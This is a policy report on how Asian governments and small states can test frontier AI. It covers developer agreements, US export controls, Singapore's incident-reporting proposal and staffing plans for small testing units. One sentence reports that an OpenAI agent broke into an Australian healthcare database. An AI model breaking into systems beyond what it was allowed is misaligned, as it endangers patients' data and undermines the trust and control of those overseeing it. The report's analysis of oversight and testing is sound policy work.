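In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws across all major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave the model only to a selected group of firms, which could look for flaws before criminals had a similar tool. Everyone else had to wait for the repairs. Singapore's cybersecurity agency urged firms to install updates and strengthen their logins, according to the Straits Times article *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026). Giving this advice did not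 require access to the model.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted "certain trusted partners" for one of the models, and Anthropic said it could supply a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The US lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). During those 18 days, foreign institutes apparently had no special claim to either model, even if their countries were US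 allies.

A member of Singapore's parliament asked how the government would secure access against further American restrictions. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that the strongest models help with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that capable models are already available for most other uses. It expects export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access, and plans to work with several providers. Using several providers is sensible for a ministry that needs a chatbot, because it can switch to another model, but it helps a safety institute less, because the institute may be unable to get the model it most needs to test. Several American providers can also become unavailable at the same time. In the same month, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

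### Four agreements with developers

Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all signed agreements on AI safety with American companies.

| Agreement | Date | Signed for the Asian side by | Promised work on testing | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and Anthropic | 29 October 2025 | Japan AI Safety Institute | Evaluation methods; monitoring of trends | Yes, according to Anthropic |
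| Singapore and Microsoft | 12 June 2026 | IMDA | Joint test methods and benchmarks, including for several languages | A subject for study |
| Korea and Anthropic | June 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Safety evaluation in Korean with Korea's institute | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Singapore and Anthropic | 14 October 2026 | MDDI | Technical exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incident response | No priority access |

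IMDA and Microsoft signed their memorandum on the day of the American order. They agreed to do joint research, share information and develop a policy framework for "trusted access" to frontier models. According to TechNode Global, the framework will start with a white paper on what governments and infrastructure operators need and what developers have to consider, so the memorandum does not itself give Singapore early access. Microsoft is also an unusual partner for this purpose. It has its own models, but its cloud service is better known for offering those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it presumably can't let Singapore test another company's unreleased model.

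Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann signed an AI safety agreement with Chng Kai Fong, permanent secretary of Singapore's digital ministry, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*. The agreement also covers research on how people adopt AI, and Anthropic offered data on the use of its models. But Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. Koh reported that organisations there can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work like anyone else.

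Japan may have done better. Anthropic's announcement of the Japanese agreement, dated 29 October in *Anthropic Expands Global Public-Sector Footprint With Japan AI Safety Agreement* (Werner, 2025), mentions only methods and trends. But in a later statement about a memorandum with Australia, Anthropic named Japan, Britain and the United States as places where early access had helped governments form an independent view of AI. It is unclear how much this meant in practice, because five months after signing, the Japanese institute still wrote that Japan needed to explore evaluating models together with companies.

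Under the Korean agreement, the country's institute is to test how safely models behave in Korean, a task that suits it. Anthropic (2026) also promised to exchange information with the science ministry about cyber threats involving AI. The company announced this less than a week after the American order, while its two strongest models were switched off.

India instead used its AI summit in February 2026 to secure voluntary commitments from leading foreign developers and several Indian ones, including a commitment to strengthen evaluation in more languages and local settings. Summit commitments cover more companies than a memorandum does, but no particular official is responsible for following up with companies that do nothing.

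Even the institutes with the best access to models can lose it. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). People in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review the strongest models. Legal powers may not secure access either. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and request access to models, but Constantin reports that it has struggled to get them, including for Mythos. An Asian institute should treat early access as a bonus and plan tests that it can run without it.

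### Investor, customer and tester

The Singapore government has several other interests in these companies. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and more than 1,500 engineers at the government's technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool. In May, MDDI announced that OpenAI would commit more than S$300 million to applied AI, training and wider access in Singapore. A partnership between Google and MDDI is also mainly about using AI, although one of its aims is a secure ecosystem.

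A poor test result could therefore embarrass a company that the state partly owns, buys from and wants to attract. There is no evidence that this conflict of interest has influenced a test. The obvious precaution is for the institute to decide what to publish without asking the fund or the agencies that promote investment.

Being a customer also gives Singapore some bargaining power. Koh reports that Singapore uses Anthropic's Claude nearly six times as much as would be expected for its population, or about as much as an average country of 36 million people, which is still a modest market. But unlike a typical memorandum of understanding, a purchase contract is binding, so a government could write testing rights into it. For example, a health ministry buying a chatbot for all its hospitals might insist on testing each new version before the supplier installs it.

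### The clauses that matter

Agreements with AI companies tend to be cautiously worded. In its memorandum with the Australian Government, for example, Microsoft says it "will engage in technical exchanges and collaborative research" with safety institutions. A company could satisfy this with a few meetings. The stronger versions in the table illustrate what a government might ask for instead.

| Clause | Vague version | Stronger version |
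|---|---|---|
| Timing | Early access where appropriate | Access ten working days before release |
| Depth | Technical exchanges | A fixed version of the model, with and without its filters, and an agreed number of runs |
| Publication | The company approves all reports | The company has 30 days to point out secrets, and then the institute publishes |
| Secrets | All information is confidential | A list of what is confidential, and of the agencies that may receive urgent warnings |
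| Exit | Either side may leave at any time | 90 days' notice, and the institute keeps its questions, logs and results |

Small institutes need more notice than large ones because they have fewer people to score the answers. Scoring 800 answers takes one speaker about 27 hours, or four and a half days at six hours a day. With two days' notice, that person could score only 360. The developer then needs time to fix any problems found in testing, so access the day before a release is little more useful than access the day after.

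The right to publish is likely to be the hardest to win. Constantin says that what evaluators may publish is unsettled, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought some control over it. Companies have a fair case for removing instructions that would help an attacker, but a much weaker one for removing a failure rate. If a company insists on approving reports, the institute should at least keep the right to say which models it asked to test and which requests the company refused.

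A confidentiality clause should protect the institute's secrets as well as the developer's. When an institute tests a model on the developer's machines, the developer can see the test questions. The agreement should forbid the developer from training on them or keeping them longer than necessary.

No exit clause could have prevented the shutdown in June, because a company can't promise to disobey its own government. An agreement can still require the company to tell the institute immediately when access ends and to let the institute download its logs. The institute should also keep its tests in a form that runs on other models. If it could repeat its medicine test on an open-weight model the next morning, it would lose only one result and could continue its programme.

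### Singapore's proposals for common safeguards

Singapore has tried to use diplomacy to get some of what it can't get from companies. Its foreign minister proposed common rules and testing standards at the United Nations in September 2026. Singapore also joined a declaration, started by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister, that calls for human control over frontier models. The European Commission and 21 other countries signed it too.

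Tan Kiat How, a minister of state in Singapore's digital ministry, wants countries to agree on credible evaluations, on when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards, and on reporting incidents (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). The safeguards might include limits on the tools a model can use, logs of its actions and a way for operators to stop it. He does not want every country to regulate AI in the same way.

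Countries will find it difficult to agree on thresholds for extra safeguards as long as their institutes measure differently. In the International Network's first joint exercise, one model's scores on the same reading test differed by more than nine points between institutes. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the model could have crossed the threshold in one country but not in another. Countries would have to agree on test settings as well as the threshold score.

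Incident reporting looks easier to start. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to report about each. They would then find a secure way to collect and exchange the reports, learn what works, and only later consider a wider framework.

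Recent events support the idea. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian healthcare database in June 2026, but the Australian prime minister did not reveal this until September. Other countries could have spent those three months checking their own systems. OpenAI has since begun to publish reports of worrying behaviour by its models, but one company's reports can't show whether its competitors' models have the same problem.

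### What the pilot would borrow from aviation

Wong compared the pilot project with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Under international rules, the purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and the country that built the aircraft can take part. Some countries also have confidential schemes for reporting near misses. In the American scheme, pilots report to the space agency NASA instead of the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

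The proposal borrows the practice of paying attention to near misses. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although users also see serious failures. If a hospital chatbot recommends ten times the right dose and a pharmacist catches the error, nobody is harmed, so the hospital may have no duty to report it. But another hospital using the same chatbot would want to know.

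Countries should pool such reports because a rare fault is hard to spot in one country's reports alone. Suppose a chatbot makes this mistake once in 100,000 conversations and each of five countries has 20,000 conversations a month. Over three months, one country expects 0.6 cases and has only a 12 per cent chance of seeing at least two, which might be enough to suspect a pattern. The five together expect three cases and have an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least two. This assumes that people notice every mistake and that all five countries put it in the same category. If one country files it as a translation error and another as a medical error, they may never connect the cases.

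Aviation's protection for people who report mistakes will be harder to copy. A hospital that fears a lawsuit, or a supplier that fears losing a contract, will keep quiet unless the pilot programme hides its name or limits how others can use the report. Evidence is also harder to obtain than in aviation, where investigators can recover a flight recorder from a wreck. The record of what an AI agent did may be stored on the developer's machines in another country.

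It is unclear which governments will take part. Developers' cooperation will matter at least as much, and so far it has been polite but vague. Two weeks before Wong made the proposal, Sellitto responded to earlier Singaporean calls for faster warnings by saying that Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves the company to decide what is responsible. A pilot could initially avoid this problem by collecting reports from public hospitals and government agencies, which can describe what they saw without a developer's permission.

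### Agreements between governments

Japan has made the most detailed offer to South-East Asia. The ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers (2026) adopted a statement in Hanoi on 15 January 2026 that covers AI testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, and names an ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing. The ministers assigned this work to ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance. For ASEAN AI Safe, they mention a partnership programme focused on training. If other partners divide the work this way, the new network may become a training body while the working group organises the tests.

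The ministers also want to compare ASEAN's guides with the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 group of rich democracies wrote for developers of advanced AI. A clause-by-clause table of the two would save companies from proving the same thing twice. The statement sets no budget or deadline, so an official who wants to use it should start by asking Japan for something specific, such as trainers for a test in Khmer.

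At the ASEAN meetings in Manila in November 2026, Malaysia also called for closer ASEAN-China cooperation on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). This was a request rather than an agreement. A practical first step would be a joint test with one of the Chinese institutions that already run evaluations, because the association that represents them abroad has no testers.

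Singapore and Britain signed a memorandum of cooperation on 6 November 2024, two weeks before the International Network's launch. Their digital ministers signed it, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *New Singapore-UK Agreement to strengthen global AI safety and governance* (2024). The memorandum covers safety research, common norms and standards, and frameworks for testing AI throughout its life, as Thian reported in *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. The United States included cooperation between the national institutes in the wider technology agreements it signed with Japan and South Korea in October 2025. These agreements give the institutes' work high-level political support, but they also tie it to trade and industrial policy, which can change for reasons unrelated to safety.

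### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

*ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (Aqil, 2026), a report on a panel discussion in September, describes South-East Asia as caught between two larger initiatives. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States offers members coordinated investment and a place among its trusted suppliers and customers. In return, it asks them to protect sensitive technology and avoid depending on countries that could use their supplies as a weapon, mainly China. By February 2026 the signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India.

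China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China launched it a year later. China says it is open to all and will especially benefit developing countries through shared technology, help with training and more influence over global rules. It seems to require less of its members on trade than Pax Silica does, but each new member strengthens China's claim to lead AI governance.

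Joining only Pax Silica makes most sense for a country that produces chips, mines minerals or wants American data centres, and less for one that mainly wants to test models. The American order of June 2026 made no exception for Japan, South Korea or Singapore, even though all three had signed the declaration six months earlier. Membership may also bring pressure from Washington. Constantin notes that OpenAI and Google have sold advanced AI to the Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which American export controls do not forbid. If Washington decided to stop such sales, it would probably expect its partners to help.

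Joining only the Chinese organisation could suit a poorer country that needs training and infrastructure and is unlikely to get early access to American models anyway. An early member can also help write the rules. But the country can use Chinese open-weight models without joining, and joining might make American companies more cautious about sharing sensitive information with the country's safety institute.

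A country that joins both can get chips from one side and training from the other, and neither side can take its support for granted. Singapore already does something similar without belonging to both, since it signed Pax Silica but has also worked with a Chinese laboratory on red teaming. However, an American company may refuse to let an institute test an unreleased model on machines that a Chinese partner supplied, and a Chinese laboratory may hesitate to share its methods with a close partner of the Americans. The institute could keep separate machines and staff for each side, but a team of five would struggle to do this.

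Staying out requires nothing of a government and leaves it free to work with either side on particular tests. But the government would have no say in either group's rules, which might later become conditions for buying chips or services.

A state with few specialists should decide whether to join either initiative mainly on the basis of trade, investment and diplomacy, because neither offers much that a small testing team needs. If it joins one, it should keep its safety institute out of the negotiations and let the institute continue testing American and Chinese models by the same method.

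## What states with few specialists can build

Most Asian governments have no institute that could sign an agreement with a company like Anthropic or take part in a joint test. Several have an AI office, an AI law or a good laboratory, each of which can serve some of an institute's functions.

In mid-2025 Chua and colleagues divided South-East Asia into two groups. Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines had national AI strategies and had adopted, or nearly adopted, broad voluntary rules. The other five had published no strategy. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, listed 45 AI policy documents for Singapore since 2020 in its policy database, 23 for the Philippines, 18 for Indonesia, 17 for Thailand, 16 for Vietnam and 12 for Malaysia. These counts are a poor guide to testing capacity, since Malaysia has the fewest documents of the six but is the one now building an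 institute.

### Five governments with AI offices but no institute

Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament on 24 November 2026 that the government was developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). As part of a body called AI Malaysia, the institute will research and test AI risks and develop evaluation methods and safety standards. Its opening date, budget and size do not seem to be public. The National AI Office already handles policy, and the government planned to formalise it on 28 July 2026, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

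The government plans to create legal powers through an AI Governance Bill, which it expects to table in early 2027. The bill would cover organisations that use AI as well as developers, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). High-risk systems would face testing and human oversight. The bill would also set up incident reporting, with the health ministry and the ministry for women and families handling cases in their own fields. Gobind mentioned the risk of children becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots.

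In February 2025 the think tank ISIS Malaysia argued that a regional network might be more practical than separate national institutes. It also warned that Malaysia's National AI Office had to build expertise at home before it could lead others. Malaysia now plans to have both an institute and the network's headquarters, which is probably wise, because a host without its own testers would have to send its technical questions to Singapore.

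Thailand divides the work among several government bodies. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency, under the digital ministry, runs an AI governance centre that writes voluntary guidance. In mid-2025 only Thailand and Singapore had procedures for managing the risks of generative AI. A Thai decree that borrowed the EU's method of sorting AI systems by risk was still a draft then. Thailand's technical capacity looks stronger than its legal powers, because the national computing laboratory, NECTEC, has worked on Thai-language software for decades. Chua and colleagues suggest that Thailand concentrate on medical AI, but also cite it as a country whose policies can be too general to apply.

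Vietnam has the strongest powers of the five. Its AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, with the science ministry in the lead. Kashyap explains that systems already in use have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. Foreign suppliers of high-risk systems must keep a contact point in Vietnam. If a system needs certification before use, the supplier also needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Two days before the law took effect, an industry association that includes Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium.

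Vietnam is likely to struggle most with testing. By mid-2025 the government had taken first steps towards state-backed safety research, but Chua and colleagues list its national innovation centres among the initiatives that still needed following through. A certificate will give little assurance if the certifier can only read the supplier's own test results, which are probably from tests in English.

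In the Philippines, the departments of science, trade and information technology share responsibility for AI, and none appears to have a general power to test or stop a system. The privacy commission can act when a system misuses personal data. The science department's Advanced Science and Technology Institute does AI research. Chua and colleagues see auditing as the country's speciality within the region, and the large outsourcing industry might help with that because it employs many people used to checking text against written rules. But Chua and colleagues also found that governments often discuss programmes to train specialists but rarely carry them out, and gave the Philippines as an example.

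Indonesia's communications and digital ministry leads on AI policy, though several other bodies contribute. Two presidential regulations, one on an AI roadmap and one on ethics, were still awaiting the president's signature in September 2026. The financial regulator, OJK, had already issued its own guidance on AI for banks. Indonesia has a national research agency and a public-private body for AI research, KORIKA, whose president attended the Bletchley summit. The country's main technical handicap may be data, because government statistics are uneven in quality and hundreds of regional languages have little digital text.

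### Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Timor-Leste

In Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Timor-Leste, a ministry or agency for telecommunications, technology or digital government usually handles AI along with many other duties, and it has few powers specific to AI. In 2025 Brunei was basing its guidelines on ASEAN and British documents, which is sensible for a small civil service. Cambodia has developed translation tools for Khmer, so it has at least a few people who could help write a test. A representative of the UN Development Programme advised developing countries like Laos to put basic digital skills and infrastructure before computing power and research. Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN in October 2025, is still building basic public services and worries mostly about misinformation, deepfakes and cybercrime.

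Several of these governments have turned to UNESCO's assessment of whether a country is prepared to develop and govern AI. Governments can use it to identify the laws and skills they lack, but it does not test any AI system. Chua and colleagues propose paying for such assessments with small grants from Japanese and EU funds for ASEAN. They also recommend passing privacy and cybersecurity laws before anything more advanced. That order makes sense for legislation, but a hospital in Vientiane can buy a chatbot long before parliament passes a privacy law, so some simple testing should not have to wait.

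South Asia has no clear example of a public unit that tests AI systems outside India. Pakistan and Nepal adopted national AI policies in 2025, but neither appears to have such a unit.

### From a contact point to a national institute

The table sets out five options, from the least demanding to the most. The staff numbers are rough estimates.

| Option | Tasks | People | What it must borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
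| Contact point | Pass on warnings; collect incident reports; list the AI systems that public bodies use | One official and a deputy, part-time | All testing and most technical advice |
| Unit in a cybersecurity or standards agency | Run ready-made tests; handle incidents; check suppliers' documents | 3 to 6 | Software, test questions, native speakers, results on frontier models |
| University partnership | Write and score tests in local languages | 1 or 2 officials and 3 to 5 part-time researchers | Legal authority, access to official records, software |
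| Shared regional team | Run one test in several languages; keep a common bank of questions | 6 to 10, lent by several states | Native speakers and records of use from each state |
| National institute | Do research; test whole systems in depth; negotiate with developers | 20 to 30 | Tests for weapons and cyberattack risks; early access to models |

A contact point costs almost nothing and is the option a government has least excuse to skip. If Singapore discovers that a model's safeguards fail in Malay, a warning helps Brunei only if someone there reads it and knows which ministries use the model. The official can also give ministries standard terms for their contracts with AI suppliers. Kashyap suggests four such terms:

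- advance notice when the supplier changes the model
- a deadline for reporting incidents
- cooperation with official inspections
- a right to suspend use.

One lawyer can draft these clauses, and every ministry can copy them. If a supplier refuses to disclose its test results, the buyer has to test more, use the product for fewer tasks, or do without it.

A small unit can start testing quickly because Inspect and Moonshot, the free British and Singaporean tools, include many public benchmarks. A cybersecurity agency is probably a better host for the unit than a standards agency, since it already has secure computers and staff who respond to emergencies, but it may consider a dangerous medical answer outside its remit. A standards agency knows more about certification but is seldom organised for urgent work.

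Either kind of unit can reach more companies by working through regulators that already inspect them. In 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks, examined the way some of them handled AI and then issued recommendations based on what worked well. It cannot fine a bank for departing from them, but its inspectors can examine how well the bank follows them and scrutinise it more closely if it does not. The bank does the testing and pays for it. A four-person unit in another country could write the test method for that country's central bank inspectors to use. This approach does not cover products that no regulator inspects, such as a shop's chatbot.

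A university can supply linguists, medical staff and computers that a ministry lacks. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four ways to develop a test: the government does it, works with a contractor, gives a grant to a third party, or leaves it to the AI company. For a small state, a grant to a university suits a test in the local language. Tests for weapons risks are better left to a foreign government with the necessary experts and security. A company's own tests are useful evidence, but the company shouldn't be the only judge of its product. The agreement with the university should include deadlines, because a ministry about to launch a chatbot may need the results before the academic year ends.

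A shared regional team could employ an engineer who would not have enough work in any single member state. ASEAN AI Safe might eventually host such a team, but a few neighbouring states could start one earlier. ASEAN already uses a formula called "ASEAN Minus X" in economic matters, under which willing members go ahead and the others join later. Chua and colleagues suggest applying it to AI safety as a fallback, which would prevent one reluctant member from holding up a joint test. The team would still need someone in each country with the authority to ask a hospital for its records.

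Even a national institute does not need to be a new legal body. France launched INESIA, its institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025 without giving it legal personality, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. Two government offices, one for national security and one for business, direct the work. Existing bodies carry it out: the cybersecurity agency, the research institute Inria, a digital regulation centre and the measurement laboratory LNE. A poorer state could copy this legal form quickly, but it would lack the experience of LNE, which had measured AI for more than 15 years and done more than 1,500 evaluations (LNE 2025).

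Most smaller ASEAN members should probably appoint a contact point now and add a small unit or a university partnership to work on their own languages. A national institute makes sense once that team regularly has to turn down useful work.

### The lead-and-leverage proposal

In a report for AI Safety Asia and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Chua and colleagues propose a "lead-and-leverage" model of safety research for South-East Asia. Better-equipped countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines, would do the research and share the results. The others would adopt what worked without paying for the early stages, and spend their money on more pressing problems at home.

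The best argument for this proposal is that much of the work of testing is the same everywhere. Cambodia can use Moonshot rather than write its own tool, and it can learn from earlier testers that a limit on answer length can ruin an arithmetic score. It can also rely on foreign results for some abilities that depend little on the user's language, such as finding flaws in computer code.

One objection to borrowed tests is that they miss local languages and uses. A good result in English is weak evidence of a good result in Thai, as the gap between English and Japanese in the International Network's joint tests suggests. Kashyap goes further and says that a model's performance on English data is no evidence of how it reads Thai medical notes or Indonesian loan files. That is slightly too strong, since a model that misunderstands drug doses in English will probably misunderstand them in Thai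 as well.

Even a perfect translation of Singapore's questions would miss differences in how people use AI, which are harder to spot than differences in language. Cambodian patients, for example, may know a medicine by a local brand name, combine it with a traditional remedy, or type Khmer in Latin letters.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Cambodia needs 400 test questions about medicines and that each takes half an hour to write. Writing them all from scratch would take 200 hours. If Cambodia instead borrowed 300, spent eight minutes translating and checking each, and wrote 100 new ones about local brands and habits, the work would take 40 hours plus 50, or 90 in all. Borrowing would still save more than half the time, but a schedule based on translation and checking alone would leave out the 50 hours needed to write the new questions.

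The proposal is therefore sound if followers adapt the tests and do not simply accept the results. They should also prefer borrowing methods to borrowing scores, because a score may be out of date by the time they receive it.

How much a country can reuse other countries' tests depends on its language. Brunei can use Malay tests almost unchanged. Laos might adapt Thai tests, because the two languages are closely related. Timor-Leste could use Portuguese tests but would need its own for Tetum. Khmer has no close relative among the region's other national languages, so Cambodia needs its own testers more than a richer country like Brunei does. Cambodia would also be the natural country to lead work on Khmer tests, whatever its general readiness.

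A more serious weakness is that few states are ready to lead. According to the paper itself, Thailand and the Philippines had taken only first steps towards state-backed safety research by mid-2025. At first the region would depend mostly on Singapore, which has its own priorities and no particular reason to study rural clinics. The other states could offer native speakers to score Singapore's tests, for example, and ask in return for a say in which subjects it studies.

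### Applying the French advice on scarce resources

According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA advises evaluators with little time or money to settle first which decision the evaluation should inform, begin with light tests, and state the limits of their work. A hypothetical case shows how a small unit could follow this advice.

If Cambodia's health ministry wanted to put a Khmer chatbot for questions about medicines into rural clinics, it could launch the chatbot on its own, launch it with a nurse checking every answer, or wait. Before anyone wrote the test questions, the ministry and the testers would agree on what the ministry would do for each result. It would wait if the chatbot gave dangerous advice more than 5 per cent of the time, launch with a nurse checking the answers if the rate was between 1 and 5 per cent, and launch without the nurse if it was below 1 per cent. If the minister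 had already promised to launch next month whatever the result, the testers should spend their time on another product or on training the nurses.

The light test has only 50 questions, so people can score every answer by hand in a day. If 10 of the 50 answers are dangerous, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 11 to 33 per cent. Even the lower bound is well above 5 per cent, so the ministry waits and the testers can stop testing.

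A clean result is much weaker evidence, because when a test of *n* questions finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For 50 questions that is 6 per cent, too high to rule out any of the three choices. The testers would then move on to 400 questions, where a clean result lowers the limit to about 0.75 per cent and supports a launch without the nurse. Two or three dangerous answers in 400 would not support that launch, even though the measured rate is below 1 per cent.

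Small tests often miss rare faults. If one conversation in 200 leads to a dangerous answer, a test of 50 typical questions has a 78 per cent chance of missing the problem (0.995⁵⁰). With 10,000 conversations a month, about 50 patients would receive such an answer. Testers should also ask directly about the worst cases, such as fatal drug combinations and doses for infants, and report those results separately because they are a poor measure of average performance.

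The report should state the test's limits and, as ISED recommends, any conflict of interest. In the Cambodian case, the main limits could go in a short paragraph, which a minister is much more likely to read than an appendix. It would give the chatbot's version and the test date, and explain that pharmacists wrote the questions, that nobody tested spoken Khmer, and that the result no longer applies once the supplier changes the model.

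There is no agreement yet on how much testing is enough. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open research question whether using versions of a test that need less computing power is good practice. The EU is studying how tests can reveal risks without overburdening developers, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). Until there is agreement, a small unit can at least explain why it stopped testing when it did.

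### A year in the life of a five-person unit

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A government places five people in its cybersecurity agency: a head, an engineer, two testers who speak the main local languages, and an incident officer. Each works 46 weeks a year, which gives the team 230 person-weeks.

| Work | Person-weeks | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-language testing | 100 | 43% | 10 tests of 400 questions each |
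| Incident handling | 50 | 22% | 10 serious cases and 300 minor ones |
| Advice to ministries | 50 | 22% | Advice on 50 purchases |
| Foreign meetings | 30 | 13% | 5 trips for two people, and a share in one joint test |

Each test takes ten person-weeks. The unit spends one week settling the decision with the ministry and three preparing questions, assuming it can borrow most of them. Setting up and running the test takes a week and a half. Scoring takes a week, with two people each reading all 400 answers. Checking the logs for faults takes another week and a half. The unit spends the last two weeks writing the report and discussing it with the ministry and the supplier.

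If the country has two main languages, a unit that can run ten tests a year can test only five products in both. If a ministry wants a product retested after the supplier fixes a fault, fewer tests are left for other ministries.

In this plan, a serious incident takes ten working days and a minor one takes half a day. The unit has nobody on duty at night or at weekends, so the host agency's emergency staff would have to take the first call. Advice on a purchase takes one person a week, which is enough time to read the supplier's documents and suggest contract terms but not to test the product.

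The five trips take ten person-weeks, preparing for them and following up takes ten more, and coordinating the joint test takes the last ten. Foreign meetings can easily take too much of a small unit's time, because each invitation looks reasonable by itself. If this work grew from 30 person-weeks to 80 at the expense of testing, the unit could do only five tests a year and would have less to contribute at the meetings.

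Even if everything goes to plan, the unit does no research of its own, builds no realistic test environments for agents, and relies on foreign institutes for work on weapons and cyberattack risks. It has no time to use early access to unreleased models, so an agreement with a developer would be mostly symbolic. The plan also sets aside no time for management or training, so the unit would probably produce less than planned.

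The unit also has no spare staff time. If a crisis takes 40 person-weeks, the unit has to drop four tests. If someone leaves and the post stays empty for six months, it loses a tenth of its staff time for the year. Okolo and Raji note that large technology companies in richer countries offer salaries and resources that organisations in poorer ones struggle to match, so staff are likely to leave. At least two people should be able to do each job, starting with the engineer's.

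If the unit has to cut back, it should cut trips before tests, and tests of minor products before incident handling. It could also reduce its advisory work by giving ministries a checklist for ordinary purchases and reviewing only systems that could injure someone or deny them a public service.

### Groups outside government

AI Safety Asia, founded in 2024, is the best-known non-governmental group working on AI safety across South-East Asia. It brings officials and experts together, does research and trains people. Between September 2024 and March 2025 it held six roundtables with more than 30 speakers and over 1,000 participants, with every South-East Asian country represented. Its policy database lets an official who works alone on AI see what neighbouring governments have written. The group is strong in contacts and policy but is not known for testing models. The size and source of its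 budget are unclear.

Groups outside government also test AI systems. The American non-profit Humane Intelligence helped IMDA run Singapore's first red teaming challenge in late 2024, with participants from nine Asian countries. Concordia AI in Beijing, and Digital Futures Lab and Karya in India, also test or study models. Such groups can often recruit speakers of a minority language faster than a ministry can, and they may publish results that officials would prefer to delay.

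These groups usually depend on foundations, companies or government grants. A foundation can change its priorities, a company may not welcome criticism of its products, and a government grant ends with the project. Donors' priorities may also differ from the region's. In a survey that AI Safety Asia ran alongside its roundtables, close to 70 per cent of participants wanted governments to prioritise societal risks, such as misinformation and lost jobs, over existential ones. A foundation that worries mainly about existential risks might fund training that has little to offer an official dealing with voice fraud.

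Access to records is another limit, because a non-governmental group can't order a hospital to hand them over and the law may bar a ministry from sharing them. A two-day training course can teach an official what to ask a supplier, but it won't turn them into a tester. Officials would learn more by working beside experienced testers on a product their own ministry is about to buy. Chua and colleagues suggest secondments and placements for researchers, which could make this possible.

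Before the work begins, a government that relies on such a group should ask it to name its donors and any ties to the supplier. The contract should also give the government the questions, the scoring rules and the logs, so that its own staff or a local university can repeat the test if the group loses its funding.

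## How to tell whether an institute or a network works

A five-person unit that runs ten tests a year will eventually have to show its finance ministry what the tests achieved. Activity, such as meetings and guides, is the easiest to report. Output, meaning finished tests or tools that other people use, takes more work. But the ministry is paying for effects, such as a safer model or a cancelled purchase, and an institute can produce plenty of activity and output without having any effect.

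### Who holds the proof

| Result | Record that would prove it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Activity: a meeting or guide | Programme and attendance list; the guide and its earlier versions | The institute |
| Output: a test | Report with the model version, settings and scoring rule; logs | The institute |
| Output: a tool that others use | Bug reports from outsiders; model documentation that names the tool | Developers and other institutes |
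| Effect: a changed model | Release notes and a second test | The developer; the institute for the second test |
| Effect: a refused or delayed purchase | Tender file or minutes that cite the test | The ministry that was buying; the state auditor |
| Effect: a rewritten rule | Drafts from before and after the test; replies to a consultation | The ministry that issued the rule |
| Effect: an incident handled sooner | Times of the first report, the warning and the response | The hospital or agency that responded |

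Other organisations hold nearly all the evidence of effects. Anyone who reads only an institute's own reports will therefore find mostly activity, even if the institute is doing well. A fairer procedure has five steps:

1. List every test the institute finished in the past year or two, including those that found nothing wrong.
2. Find out which decision each test was meant to inform, and who made it.
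3. Ask that person or organisation for a document showing what happened.
4. Check the dates, because a supplier may have planned a fix before the test.
5. Ask what would probably have happened without the test.

A useful test may have no visible effect, because a product that passes goes on sale as planned. If an institute tests ten products and three fail, counting only changed decisions would give it a success rate of at most 30 per cent and would reward it for failing more products. A better measure is how often the ministry responds to a result as it agreed to before the test. If it does so for nine of the ten products, the rate is 90 per cent.

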